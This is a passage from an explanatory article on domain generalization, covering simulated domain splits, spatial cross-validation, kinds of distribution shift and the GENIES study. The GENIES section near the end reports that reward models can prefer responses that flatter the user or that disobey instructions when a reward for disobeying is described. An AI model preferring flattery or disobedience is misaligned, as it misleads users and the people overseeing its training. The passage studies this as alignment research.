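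A second version reduces the noise by keeping a running average of the source gradient, weighted 99% on the previous average and 1% on the current gradient. It uses this average to detect conflicts and to project the target gradient. If the true gradient stayed constant and the noise were independent across batches, the average would have 1/199 of the variance of a single batch's gradient. The actual step still uses the current source gradient. The projected target gradient can oppose it, because the projection only makes the target gradient perpendicular to the average.

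Conflicts also varied widely within the network, so a third version checks each block of parameters separately. The upper layers of the speech encoder conflicted in more than 60% of steps, perhaps because they represent the speaker and the recording conditions. Over the whole network, conflicts occurred in roughly 45–60% of steps at the start of training. The rate fell to about 30% with projection and levelled off above that with ordinary MLDG.

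### Similar sentences, new combinations

*Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (Conklin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does the opposite and pairs examples that resemble each other, with the aim of training parsers to handle familiar words in unfamiliar combinations. A parser that has learned "The cat gives the dog a gift" should also understand "The dog gives the cat a gift", but neural networks often fail such tests, possibly because they memorize long stretches of a sentence as single units.

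This method builds its virtual source and target from individual training examples rather than from domains. The source is a random batch, and the target consists of a partner drawn for each example in that batch. The probability of choosing a partner is proportional to $\exp(k/\eta)$, where $k$ is its similarity to the original example. A smaller $\eta$ favors similar partners more strongly. If two candidates have similarities of 0.55 and 0.39, the first is five times as likely as the second when $\eta=0.1$, but only 17% more likely when $\eta=1$. The trial step and the objective are the same as in DG-MAML.

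The sentence "The girl changed a sandwich beside the table" would likely be paired with "The girl rolled a drink beside the table". Memorizing "changed a sandwich beside the table" as a unit helps only with the first sentence, while learning what "beside the table" means helps with both.

Conklin and colleagues compare three measures of similarity. Two compare the sentences themselves, counting either the word edits needed to turn one into the other or the word sequences they share. For the example above, both mostly find sentences with the same structure and a few different words. The third compares the grammatical structure of the logical forms the parser must produce. Its matches are more varied and include "A sandwich changed" and "The block was changed by the girl". Conklin and colleagues report that this measure works better when the logical forms have a tree structure, and that training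 on similar pairs improved accuracy over ordinary training on both of their benchmarks.

The assumption is that inputs in deployment will combine known words in new ways. This suits the two benchmarks, whose designers built in that kind of shift. It would be a poor assumption for the farm database, because its column names are new.

These results are consistent with the complaint about near-identical domains, because these sentence pairs share their words but combine them differently, whereas two near-identical hospitals don't differ in any way that matters. Virtual tasks are useful when they vary the same things that deployment will vary, and we can't determine this from a single distance score.

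### The hardest available split

A cautious developer could compute the virtual target loss for several candidate splits at every step and train on the split with the highest loss. This assumes that the deployment domain will be about as hard as the hardest training domain, and hard for similar reasons.

Choosing splits in this way changes what the model optimizes. In the earlier example of three domains with best parameters at 0, 1 and 5, random splits lead MLDG to the mean, 2. Suppose instead that the only target at each step is the domain with the highest loss after the trial step, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1$. When $\theta$ is below about 2.58, the target is the domain at 5 and the update raises $\theta$; above that value, the target is the domain at 0 and the update lowers $\theta$. With small steps, training settles close to 2.58.

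This is near 2.5, the midpoint of the two extremes and the point a min-max learner would choose. If the deployment optimum is at 5, moving from 2 to 2.58 cuts the loss from 4.5 to 2.9. If the optimum is at 1, the same move raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.25. Adversarial splitting has turned a method that optimizes average performance into one that approximately optimizes worst-case performance.

The hardest domain may also be hard for reasons that won't recur in deployment. For example, a hospital with many wrong labels can dominate the choice of target, just as it can dominate the min-max rule. One could correct for this by comparing each domain's loss with that of a model trained on that domain alone, which requires training one extra model per domain.

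### Cameras and clusters as substitute domains

When the training data come from a single source, or nobody recorded where each example came from, the developer has to create the domains.

Person re-identification means finding images of the same person across cameras whose views don't overlap. The survey *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting with typically only three or four training domains, each a whole dataset with its own backgrounds and viewpoints. A developer with one dataset could treat each camera as a pseudo-domain. This would assume that a new site differs from the old one in the same way that the old site's cameras differ from each other.

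This is plausible for viewpoint, background and lighting, but less so for the people. In a re-identification dataset, the same person walks past several cameras, so holding out a camera doesn't hold out the people it recorded. At a new site, the model would see only new people. The developer could also remove the held-out camera's people from the virtual sources, but this may leave few images if most people pass most cameras.

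If there is no useful metadata, a clustering algorithm can group examples with similar features, and each cluster can serve as a domain. This assumes that the deployment domain will differ along the same features that separate the clusters. The algorithm can easily group examples by label instead of source, for instance by putting most of the cats in one cluster and most of the dogs in another. The virtual task is then to recognize dogs after a training step on cats. Comparing label proportions across clusters would reveal this problem.

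Clustering can also create shifts where none exist. Suppose patients' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and the algorithm divides them at 50. The two groups have average ages of 35 and 65. A new hospital with the same mix of patients would have the same average age as the training data, but every virtual task simulates a gap of 30 years.

### Generating new domains from one

A developer with a single domain can also manufacture others by altering its examples. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, start from a worst-case objective:

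$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{T:\,D(S,T)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the one real domain, $D$ is a distance between domains, and $\rho$ is the largest shift that the model has to withstand. Their algorithm approximates this by changing the training images step by step, each time in the direction that makes classification harder. Two further terms limit the changes:

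- A penalty keeps each altered image close to the original in the classifier's internal features, because a large move there would probably change what the image shows. The label has to stay the same.
- A reward encourages images that look unlike the real domain. To measure this, Qiao and colleagues train a second network to compress and reconstruct images from the real domain, and the reward is its reconstruction error.

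Without the reward, the altered images would stay too close to the originals to simulate much of a shift. Each round creates one new domain from the real domain and all those generated so far. The training step then resembles MLDG, with the real domain always the virtual source and every generated domain always a virtual target.

The assumption is that the deployment domain looks different from the training images but stays close to them in the model's feature space. Distance in feature space is a strange thing to make assumptions about, because the features change during training and a developer can hardly know in advance how far a new hospital's scans will be from the old ones.

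Tian and Gao (2021), in *Improving the Generalization of Meta-learning on Unseen Domains via Adversarial Shift*, use a similar worst-case objective for few-shot learning, but restrict the possible shifts much more. They multiply each channel of an image's features by one learned number and add another, using the same numbers for a whole task. They adjust these numbers to increase the loss on one task, apply them to a second task, and train on the altered task together with an unaltered third one. This treats a new domain as a uniform rescaling of features, which may suit a change of lighting or texture but can't represent a new spatial arrangement, such as organs seen from another angle.

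A less abstract approach is to list the expected changes. In *Meta-causal Learning for Single Domain Generalization*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue that shifts between image domains come mainly from changes in properties such as brightness, viewpoint and colour, which don't affect what the image shows. They define a transformation for each property, then apply a random selection to each image at random strengths. The assumption is at least easy to check against what is known about the deployment domain. It is questionable for photographs of skin lesions, for example, because the colour of a mole can be part of the diagnosis.

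Chen and colleagues warn that methods that only widen the training distribution may lose a lot of accuracy when the widened distribution still doesn't resemble the target. Their method therefore tries to estimate the shift for each test image. It applies every transformation to the image, records how much the prediction changes, and uses these changes to decide how to correct the features. However, it has no specific correction for a shift that nobody wrote a transformation for.

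### A test of shared appearance changes

Karania and Maul (2026), in *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, tested whether simulated changes in appearance help on real new domains. They trained a small network on top of a fixed image encoder to classify everyday photographs from a few labelled examples per class, then tested it on bird pictures, satellite images and photographs of skin lesions. This is few-shot learning rather than strict domain generalization.

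The modified version left half of the training tasks unchanged. In each of the others, it applied one random change to every image, both the labelled examples and the images to be classified. These changes altered brightness, contrast, saturation, colour balance and noise, and became stronger as training progressed. The experiment used five pairs of models, trained from different random seeds. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to ordinary training, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

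| Test domain | One labelled example per class | Five labelled examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | −0.06 ± 0.10 | +0.02 ± 0.14 |
| Satellite images | −0.40 ± 1.25 | −0.42 ± 1.29 |
| Skin lesions | −0.06 ± 0.30 | −0.20 ± 0.66 |

All six intervals include zero, and five of the six averages are negative. The intervals for birds are narrow enough that a gain of more than 0.2 points is unlikely, but those for satellite images still include a gain of almost 0.9 points.

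There are several possible reasons for the lack of improvement. Satellite images differ from everyday photographs in much more than brightness and colour, so the simulated shift may have been the wrong one. Ordinary training already included random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, which left less for the extra changes to add. The encoder was fixed, so training couldn't make its features less sensitive to appearance. Applying the same change to the labelled examples and the images to be classified also creates no gap between them. Karania and Maul tried a mixture in which some tasks changed the two groups independently, but with one random seed, accuracy moved by at most 0.25 points in either direction.

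### Matching the folds to the deployment sites

All of these rules rely on guesses about the deployment shift, but sometimes the developer knows enough to measure part of it. Environmental scientists often do, because they take measurements at scattered sites and use a model to fill in the rest of a map. Nearby sites tend to be similar, so a model scores better when tested close to its training sites than far from them. Spatial cross-validation therefore holds out whole blocks of neighbouring sites, but someone has to choose the block size.

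Nearest-neighbour distance matching, which Milà, Mateu, Pebesma and Meyer introduced in 2022, takes the separation from the places where the map will be used:

1. For each prediction site, measure the distance to the nearest training site.
2. For a candidate division into folds, measure the distance from each held-out site to the nearest site still in the training set.
3. Choose the division for which the two distributions of distances are most alike.

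(The original version holds out one site at a time and removes some of its neighbours from the training set until the distances match. A later version, kNNDM, looks for a suitable division into a fixed number of folds.)

Suppose six stations stand along a road, one at each kilometre from 0 to 5, and the prediction for any place is the reading at the nearest station. The expected squared error equals the distance to that station in kilometres. One customer needs predictions 1, 2 and 3 km beyond the first and last stations, and another needs them midway between neighbouring stations.

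| Use or test | Distances to the nearest training station (km) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions beyond the ends | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 |
| Predictions between stations | 0.5 at all five sites | 0.5 |
| Leave one station out | 1 at all six stations | 1 |
| Two folds, stations 0–2 and 3–5 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 |

For the first customer, leaving out one station at a time gives half the true error, while the two folds match the distances exactly and give the correct error. For the second customer, the two folds give four times the true error. Leaving out one station at a time is better but still gives twice the true error, because no two stations are less than a kilometre apart. The best split depends on the customer, so it can't be chosen from the training data alone.

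Wadoux, Heuvelink, de Bruin and Brus argued in 2021 that spatial cross-validation has no theoretical foundation as a measure of map accuracy. In their experiment with maps of forest biomass, it strongly overstated the error. Ordinary cross-validation was less biased, though they accept that it performs badly when the training sites are clustered. They recommend measuring the variable at a new random sample of places on the map, which gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy however much neighbouring places resemble each other. Distance matching avoids the overstatement caused by blocks larger than the deployment requires, but random sampling is still the better option when the extra measurements are feasible.

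Matching distances is one way of matching the amount of divergence, which in general isn't enough to make a simulated shift representative. It is enough in the road example because we assume that error grows with distance in the same way everywhere. If the road continues into mountains where conditions change faster, a site 2 km past the last station will have a larger error than a held-out station 2 km from its nearest neighbour. Distance on the map may also be the wrong measure, since two valleys 50 km apart can have more similar soil than a valley and the ridge above it. No split of these six stations can imitate a prediction site 20 km away.

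To use the method, a developer needs to know where the predictions will be made, have a measure of distance that is related to error, and believe that this relation also holds at the new sites, but doesn't need labels from them. A company with a text-to-SQL parser could apply the same idea by measuring how far each customer's schema is from the most similar training database, then drawing virtual targets that are about as far from their most similar virtual source. This would extend a validation method to training, and it would need unlabelled information from the deployment domains. A company that doesn't yet know who its new customers will be has no distances to match, so random splits are a reasonable default if those customers are likely to resemble the old ones.

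## When deployment differs from every simulated shift

New customers can also differ from the old ones in ways that no split of the old data can reproduce. All the training domains may share something that the deployment domain lacks, or the deployment domain may lie outside their range. Deployment may also change a different property of the data than the one that varies across the training domains, or the places where people use the model may not be chosen at random.

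### A property shared by every training domain

In the earlier model of hospital stays, predicting a new hospital's average from the mean of $n$ others has an expected squared error of $\tau^2(1+1/n)$. Suppose now that all the training hospitals are in a country whose insurers pay only for short stays. The new hospital is in a country without that rule, where patients stay $\delta$ days longer on average. The prediction error then has a mean of $\delta$ instead of zero and the same variance as before, so the expected squared error is

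$$\tau^2\left(1+\frac1n\right)+\delta^2.$$

With four training hospitals, $\tau = 2$ days and $\delta = 3$ days, the expected squared error at deployment rises from 5 to 14. Virtual tasks that use three of the hospitals as sources still give an expected squared error of 5.3. Adding more hospitals from the same country would lower the deployment error, but not below 13.

Splitting can't reveal the problem because the effect of the insurance rule cancels in every virtual task, as does the effect of the shared policies in the hospital chain described earlier. The developer can estimate the average stay under the rule precisely and still have no idea what it would be without it.

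The offset is hard to detect quickly even after deployment. When $\delta$ is zero, the prediction for a single new hospital has a standard error of 2.2 days, so a three-day miss looks like ordinary variation. The average miss over $M$ new hospitals has a standard error of $\tau\sqrt{1/M+1/4}$, so a three-day offset exceeds two standard errors only when $M$ is at least four.

*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory prediction (forecasting how things such as vehicles will move), divides existing recordings into seen and unseen scenarios. One function describes each scenario by some property, and another decides which scenarios to withhold. Because all the scenarios come from the same collection, their format and quality stay fixed and only the chosen property varies. This helps researchers find which property causes a model to fail. But no choice of the two functions can prepare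 a model for lower-quality recordings in deployment.

### Spider's questions repeat the schema

Spider probably has a shared property of this kind. Its annotators wrote their questions with the database schema in front of them and often reused its words. Real users may never have seen the schema, so they might ask how many people live in a city when the column is called "Population".

Wang and colleagues describe schema linking, the step in which a parser identifies the tables and columns a question mentions. Several parsers exploit the overlap in this step by checking whether a run of words in the question matches a name in the schema. This check works on databases about concerts, farms and clubs alike because the annotators worked in the same way on all of them.

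MLDG may even strengthen the parser's reliance on this overlap. In the earlier example with two features, the alignment term favoured the reliable one, which was the match between a question word and a column name. This matching works on unfamiliar databases in every virtual task drawn from Spider, so DG-MAML does not push the parser to learn an alternative.

The Chinese version of Spider removes most of the overlap between questions and schemas, because the questions are in Chinese and the schemas are in English. Wang and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious how to design matching features for this version. However, the training questions lack the overlap too, so this version doesn't show what happens when the overlap disappears only at deployment.

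Two test sets from 2021 reword questions from Spider so that they match the database schema less closely. For Spider-Syn, Gan and colleagues replaced schema words in the questions with synonyms and kept the databases and correct queries. A version of RAT-SQL with BERT scored 69.7% on the original development questions and 48.2% on the reworded ones. This comparison mostly isolates the effect of wording, although annotators may have chosen stranger synonyms than real users would. Deng and colleagues made Spider-Realistic by rewriting 508 development questions so that they no longer named the columns explicitly.

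Dr.Spider (Chang and colleagues, 2023) has 17 test sets that each alter one aspect of the database, question or query. The most robust parser in their study lost 14.0% of its performance overall and 50.7% on the hardest alteration.

Two further benchmarks come closer to commercial use but change many things at once. BIRD (2023) has 95 large databases with messy contents, and some of its questions require outside knowledge. At its release, ChatGPT answered about 40% correctly, compared with 93% for people. Spider 2.0 (2024) has 632 problems from company workflows, and some of its databases have more than a thousand columns. An agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of them, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider. Later systems have done better on both benchmarks, but this gap still shows how little a high score on Spider guaranteed at the time. Only part of the gap can be due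 to wording, because the queries are also longer and the databases much larger.

A developer who knows about the overlap can reword the training questions to add variation that no split of the databases contains. This helps with the kinds of rewording that someone thought of.

### Outside the range of the training domains

People often say that a model can interpolate between its training domains but not extrapolate beyond them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, give both words an exact meaning. An interpolation of the training distributions $P_1,\dots,P_K$ is any mixture

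$$P_\lambda=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_kP_k,\qquad \lambda_k\ge0,\quad \sum_k\lambda_k=1.$$

A clinic might draw 30% of its patients from one training hospital's population and 70% from another's. A model's loss at the clinic is then 0.3 times its loss at the first hospital plus 0.7 times its loss at the second. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so protecting against the worst mixture is the same as protecting against the worst training domain.

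This definition of interpolation is narrow. No mixture of questions about concerts and clubs contains a question about farms, so the farm database is outside the range even if it is otherwise ordinary. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention the alternative of interpolating the parameters of a model that generates the data. A hospital with an average stay of three days would then lie between hospitals with averages of two and four, even if its patients weren't a mixture of theirs.

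For extrapolation, they follow an earlier proposal and let the weights be slightly negative, down to $-\alpha$, as long as they still add up to 1. If a model's losses on three training domains are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and $\alpha=0.5$, the worst extrapolation puts weights of $-0.5$, $-0.5$ and 2 on them:

$$-0.5\times0.1-0.5\times0.2+2\times0.4=0.65.$$

The largest loss on any virtual target domain would be 0.4. The extrapolated loss follows the trend from the easier domains to the hardest one and continues beyond it. How far it continues depends entirely on $\alpha$, which can't be determined from the training data.

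A combination of domains with a negative weight may not describe any real population. If children make up 10% of the patients in one hospital and 30% in another, weights of 2 and $-1$ imply a hospital in which $-10\%$ of the patients are children. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore treat extrapolation as reweighting losses rather than as a way to construct new domains.

To compare the difficulty of the two tasks, they set up a repeated game. In each round, the learner chooses parameters, and then an adversary chooses weights that determine the loss. The learner sees this loss and can retrain before the next round. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single set of parameters that would have been best in hindsight. The theory assumes that each training domain's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. It also uses exact expected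 losses, so it excludes errors caused by having too few examples.

| | Mixtures of the training domains | Bounded extrapolations |
|---|---|---|
| Regret that no learner can avoid over $T$ rounds | Order $\log T$ | Order $\sqrt T$ if the adversary fixes its sequence in advance, order $T$ if it reacts to the learner |
| Learner that achieves this | Pooled training on all earlier rounds | For the fixed sequence, pooled training with a random term added |
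| Computation | Minimizing a convex loss | NP-hard for a fixed sequence |

NP-hard means that no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. The noisy version of pooled training avoids this problem only by assuming access to a solver for non-convex problems. The difference in regret is smaller than the difference in computation. Ignoring constants, the average regret per round after 100 rounds would be about 0.05 for mixtures and 0.1 for extrapolations against a fixed sequence.

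For mixtures, the unavoidable regret depends on how much the domains disagree, and not directly on how many there are. The lower bound is

$$\frac{g^2\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\log T,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest curvatures. The number $g$ is the length of gradient that the adversary can always force, whatever parameters the learner picks. In the earlier example with best parameters at 0, 1 and 5 and a curvature of 1, the learner does best to stand at 2.5, where $g=2.5$ and the bound is about $0.39\log T$. A hundred more domains with best parameters between 0 and 5 wouldn't change it. If all the domains had the same best parameter, $g$ would be zero.

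Extrapolation is harder because subtracting a convex loss can leave one that isn't convex. In a construction by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which is simplest with $\alpha=1$, one domain has the loss $\theta^2$ and another has $\theta^4+\theta^2/2$. Weights of 2 and $-1$ give

$$2\theta^2-\left(\theta^4+\tfrac12\theta^2\right)=\tfrac32\theta^2-\theta^4.$$

If the learner chooses a value between $-1$ and 1, the adversary plays this loss, which is at least zero there but falls to $-10$ at $\theta=2$. If the learner chooses a value outside that range, the adversary plays $\theta^2$, which is at least 1 there but zero at $\theta=0$. After many rounds, always choosing at least one of 0 or 2 would have given a much lower total loss. A real domain couldn't have an average squared error of $-10$, so this construction is better evidence about how negative weights behave mathematically than about what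 happens at new hospitals.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on pooled training, or its noisy version, for the worst sequence of domains. Another method may do better on a particular sequence, which could happen under a further assumption such as representative shift. The results don't apply directly to deep networks, because their losses aren't convex.

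Other theories describe the range of possible deployments differently. Dwork and colleagues list some that limit the mixture weights, assume known transformations that turn one domain into another, or bound the ratio of the domains' probability densities. A developer can use any of these theories without assuming that domains are drawn at random, but has to know that the relation it assumes holds.

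### A different kind of change

Distribution shifts differ in kind as well as in size. Researchers commonly distinguish three:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change, but the correct answer for a given input doesn't.
- In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the inputs that go with each label look the same.
- In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, so the same input has a different correct answer.

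Virtual tasks that simulate one kind of shift may teach the model nothing about other kinds. Suppose the training hospitals have scanners of different brightness, but 10% of patients have the disease in all of them. The classifier detects 90% of the patients with the disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. Of 1,000 patients, it flags 90 who are ill and 90 who aren't, so it learns to report a 50% chance of illness for a flagged patient. At a new hospital where half the patients have the disease, it flags 450 who are ill and 50 who aren't, so the correct figure is 90%. Training on splits may have made the classifier robust to changes in brightness, but it still reports 50% at the new hospital.

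A developer who expects this error can easily correct it. The odds of disease are 1 to 9 in the training hospitals and 1 to 1 in the new one, so multiplying the classifier's odds by 9 turns a predicted probability of 50% into 90%. The developer needs only the share of the new hospital's patients who have the disease, which the hospital may know without having labelled any scans.

Concept shift is harder to repair. Two companies may have identical database schemas and both ask for their "active customers", but one means people who ordered in the last month and the other means people who ordered in the last year. A parser that receives only the question and the schema must give both companies the same query, which will be wrong for at least one of them. No training method can change this, so the developer has to add information to the input, such as each company's definitions.

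Real deployments often combine several changes. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tests detectors of machine-written text in two ways. In the first, only the topic changes between training and test. In the second, the researchers train on one benchmark and test on another, so the language models that wrote the text may change as well as the topics. Detectors got worse in both cases, though to different degrees. Training on several pooled benchmarks didn't fully solve the problem when the detectors were tested on a benchmark left out of training. A developer who created virtual tasks by dividing one benchmark by topic would simulate only part of the change between benchmarks.

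*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses labelled attributes in existing datasets to create several shifts at once. It also cites an earlier finding that robustness to synthetic shifts doesn't guarantee robustness to natural ones. This is a reason to be cautious about manufactured domains, even when each one reasonably imitates one possible change.

### When customers select themselves

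Dwork and colleagues' guarantee applies to a new domain drawn from the same meta-distribution as the training domains. A hospital that buys a diagnostic classifier isn't a random hospital. It may be buying the classifier because it has few specialists or unusually difficult cases.

A simple bound shows how much selection can matter. Suppose the model's error exceeds the threshold at a share $\gamma$ of all hospitals, and call these hospitals bad. If selection makes each hospital at most $w$ times as likely to be a customer as a random draw would, the share of bad customers is at most $w\gamma$. With 5% bad hospitals and $w=4$, up to 20% of customers could be bad. If one hospital in 20 buys the model, $w$ can be as high as 20, and every customer could be bad.

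That extreme is unlikely unless the reasons for buying are closely related to the reasons for failure. Choosing the training hospitals at random doesn't protect against it, because the selection happens afterwards. If the developer knows its likely customers, it can draw the training or test hospitals from that group. Distance matching, described earlier for environmental maps, applies the same remedy when distance predicts error well.

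### Domains in order of time

Time also breaks exchangeability, because deployment always comes after training. Suppose a measurement starts at 1 and rises by one unit a year, and the model predicts its value in an unseen year by averaging the values from all the years it has. The table gives the squared errors.

| Years of data | Predicting the middle year from the others | Average when leaving out each year in turn | Predicting the next year |
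|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3.1 | 9 |
| 9 | 0 | 8.4 | 25 |

Leave-one-year-out validation estimates the error at about a third of its true value, because most held-out years lie between other years. Adding four more years of data makes the prediction for the next year much worse, because they pull the average further into the past, though the middle year is still predicted perfectly.

*Evolving Domain Generalization* (2022) makes the same comparison on images of rotated handwritten digits, where the domains form an ordered sequence. When the unseen domain was in the middle of the sequence, pooled training improved with more source domains, though not noticeably beyond about seven. When the unseen domain was next in the sequence, more source domains didn't necessarily help unless the method used the pattern of change.

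The obvious remedy is to make every virtual target later than all its virtual sources. In the example, this favours a model that repeats the latest year's value. That model has a squared error of 1 on every such virtual task and on the next real year. The remedy relies on the trend continuing, and would still not account for a sudden change of policy.

Automatic judges, which are models trained to assess other language models' answers, have this problem too. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) points out that most studies test a fixed judge on a fixed dataset, while the models that produce the answers keep changing. It proposes separate measures of how well a judge assesses answers from newer models and from older ones. Randomly dividing existing models into virtual sources and targets would mix these two cases, but a deployed judge will mostly assess answers from newer models.

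### Deployment chosen by an adversary

A fraudster who produces fake speech can try several generators and use whichever one the detector misses. If a detector catches fakes from 19 of 20 generators and misses all fakes from the last, it fails 5% of the time when the generator is chosen at random, but every time against a fraudster who has found the last generator by testing. The average loss over random virtual targets does little to predict the loss against such a fraudster, however many generators the developer uses.

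The min-max learner described earlier is a better match because it optimizes for the worst training domain. But its adversary can only choose from the known generators or mixtures of them, while a real adversary can invent a new generator. Regular retraining helps limit the damage by letting the developer learn from each new attack.

Rosenfeld and colleagues object to treating every deployment in this way. They argue that distribution shift is rarely adversarial in practice, and that researchers use worst-case objectives because they want good performance everywhere, not because they expect an opponent. If a model trained for the worst case keeps receiving data from the same domain, it is sensible to expect that domain will probably come up again and to train for it, even if performance elsewhere suffers somewhat. They accept that the worst-case approach is appropriate for a safety-critical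 application in which one mistake could be fatal.

### Matching the simulated shift in an image experiment

A researcher can measure how much a mismatch hurts performance by keeping the final test fixed and varying only the simulated shifts. Chao and colleagues did this with Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in several styles. They used its clip art and product photographs, and divided the 65 object types into 25 for training, 15 for validation and 25 for testing.

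In each test task, the model was given one or five labelled product photographs of each of five new objects, and then had to recognize the same objects in clip art. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy. The model was a prototypical network, which learns features from images and assigns each image to the class whose labelled examples are nearest. The three rows differ only in the training tasks.

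| Styles in the training tasks (labelled examples → images to recognize) | Accuracy with one example per class | Accuracy with five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Product photographs → clip art | 29.6% | 35.0% |
| Clip art → clip art | 27.5% | 34.2% |
| Product photographs → product photographs | 26.4% | 28.3% |

Training on the matching shift was best in both columns. Chao and colleagues attribute the differences to what they call meta-domain shift, where training and test tasks come from different distributions.

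The matched model also had the advantage of being the only one trained on both styles. With five examples per class, the model trained only on clip art came within 0.8 points of it, while the one trained without clip art was 6.7 points behind. Training on clip art seems to explain most of that gap. A fairer control would train on both styles but keep each task within one style. If the matched tasks still did better, the shift itself would be responsible.

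The remaining 0.8 points are also uncertain. Chao and colleagues give 95% intervals of 0.1 to 0.4 points for their accuracies, but they calculate these over test tasks, so the intervals don't show how much the results would vary across training runs. The experiment supports the claim that mismatched training tasks can be worse, but gives little evidence of how much of the loss comes from the mismatch.

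### Rankings that reverse

In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) ask whether the few-shot method that does best on familiar kinds of task also does best on unfamiliar ones. They compare tests on tasks from the training distribution (in-distribution) with tests on tasks from a different distribution (out-of-distribution).

Most few-shot image benchmarks are out-of-distribution. The standard training set of miniImageNet, for instance, has 64 classes, which give about 900 million ordered five-class tasks, and the test tasks use only other classes. Setlur and colleagues explain that dividing the classes at random doesn't randomly divide a single set of tasks between training and test. It does make the old and new classes exchangeable, so a training procedure that repeatedly prepared for classes it had never used would largely remove the mismatch.

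The table shows two of the four methods tested: prototypical networks and a method that fits a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, to learned features. In the shoe tasks, the model has to recognize shoes with a particular pair of attributes.

| Test tasks | Prototypical network | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes, same task distribution, 50 training tasks | 77.7% | 74.1% |
| Shoes, new attributes | 74.7% | 72.8% |
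| miniImageNet, new classes | 76.2% | 77.7% |

The order is the same in both rows for shoes, so the kind of image matters as well as the novelty of the tasks. But when Setlur and colleagues tested the miniImageNet models on new pictures of the classes they were trained on, the prototypical network did better, so novelty alone was enough to reverse the order on that benchmark.

The better training choice also differed between old and new classes. For several methods, using the same few labelled pictures of each class throughout training improved accuracy on new classes and lowered it on old ones. When Setlur and colleagues trained a simplified version of MAML, a higher learning rate was better for old classes and a lower one for new classes. Tuning a method on one kind of task may therefore make it worse on the other.

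Validation on unfamiliar classes doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may be unfamiliar in a different way from the test classes. On the FC-100 benchmark, whose designers put each group of related classes entirely into training or testing, choosing among saved versions of a model by validation score lost 0.7 to 1.2 points of test accuracy, while the best versions of different methods often differed by less than 1.5 points. Validation on the old classes worked well on one benchmark and badly on another.

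Even when test classes are chosen at random, using too few of them can rank two models in the wrong order. Setlur and colleagues compared two models on 100 random sets of 20 classes, drawn from 120 unused classes over which the models' true accuracies differed by 0.5 points. The worse model scored higher on 15% of the sets. On another 25%, the better model's lead was more than twice its true size. With 552 unused classes and test sets of 160, and two models that again differed by 0.5 points, the worse model never scored higher.

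### GENIES and shifts that nobody can test

Training language models to follow instructions is an extreme case. People can check whether a model has written a sensible grocery list, but they may be unable to judge its answer to a question beyond human expertise. If a developer trains on answers that people can check and relies on the model to generalize to those they can't, the developer will never have labelled examples from the deployment domain.

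Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, propose testing methods on shifts that are loosely analogous to this one. They compare these shifts to the wind tunnels in which engineers test aircraft parts. They argue that a method that controls generalization on all 69 shifts is more likely to do so when the stakes are higher. This applies the representative-shift assumption to the choice of a training method instead of a single training step.

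Each shift pairs a source dataset for training with a target dataset for testing. The models are reward models, which pick which of two responses follows an instruction better, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. In some shifts, the two datasets look very different. Others test for a particular mistake, such as choosing the answer that flatters the user.

The two kinds of shift gave very different results. LLaMA-30B, a language model from 2023, scored 84% on questions about American history after training on Python programming problems. But after training on ordinary instructions, it preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the instruction described a \$100 reward for disobeying. A developer who had tested only the shifts between unrelated subjects would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows instructions.

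Another shared property may be part of the explanation. Language models tend to assign higher probability to correct responses, since there are many odd ways to get something wrong. Choosing the more probable response was right 78% of the time on the source datasets for the large changes of subject and 67% on those for the probing shifts. On the target datasets, the trained reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of examples, more than the 66% on which it was correct.

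Clymer and colleagues tested whether the reward model had picked up the rule as a shortcut. If it had, it should make the same mistakes as the rule more often when the rule works better on the source data. They found only a weak correlation of 0.2. They suggest instead that features common in pretraining text are easier for the model to detect, but call their evidence for this weak.

They then selected 15 difficult shifts as a benchmark and compared seven ways of adapting the model. Their main measure is

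$$\text{differential elicitation}=\frac{S-Z}{T},$$

where $S$ is target accuracy after training on the source, $Z$ is the accuracy of choosing the more probable response, and $T$ is the accuracy the model can reach with target data. LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune by training a small number of added weights, averaged 4%. The best method, which looks for a single direction in the model's internal activations that separates good from bad responses, averaged 12%. A method that reached $T$ on every shift would average about 48%.

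The comparison is somewhat unfair to LoRA, since Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 shifts partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them. Across all the large changes of subject, both methods averaged 7%, but on the probing shifts the alternative was still ahead, by 14% to 9%. The alternative did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 benchmark shifts. None of the seven methods was consistently best, so a developer couldn't find the best method on a few shifts and expect it to be best on the rest.

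Results carried over better between models than between methods and shifts. Across the 69 shifts, LLaMA-30B's accuracy after LoRA fine-tuning correlated at 0.90 with that of a model about a quarter of its size. Small models can therefore help predict which shifts will cause trouble for somewhat larger ones. Clymer and colleagues warn that this may not hold for much larger models, because the models they tested are all within a factor of ten in size.

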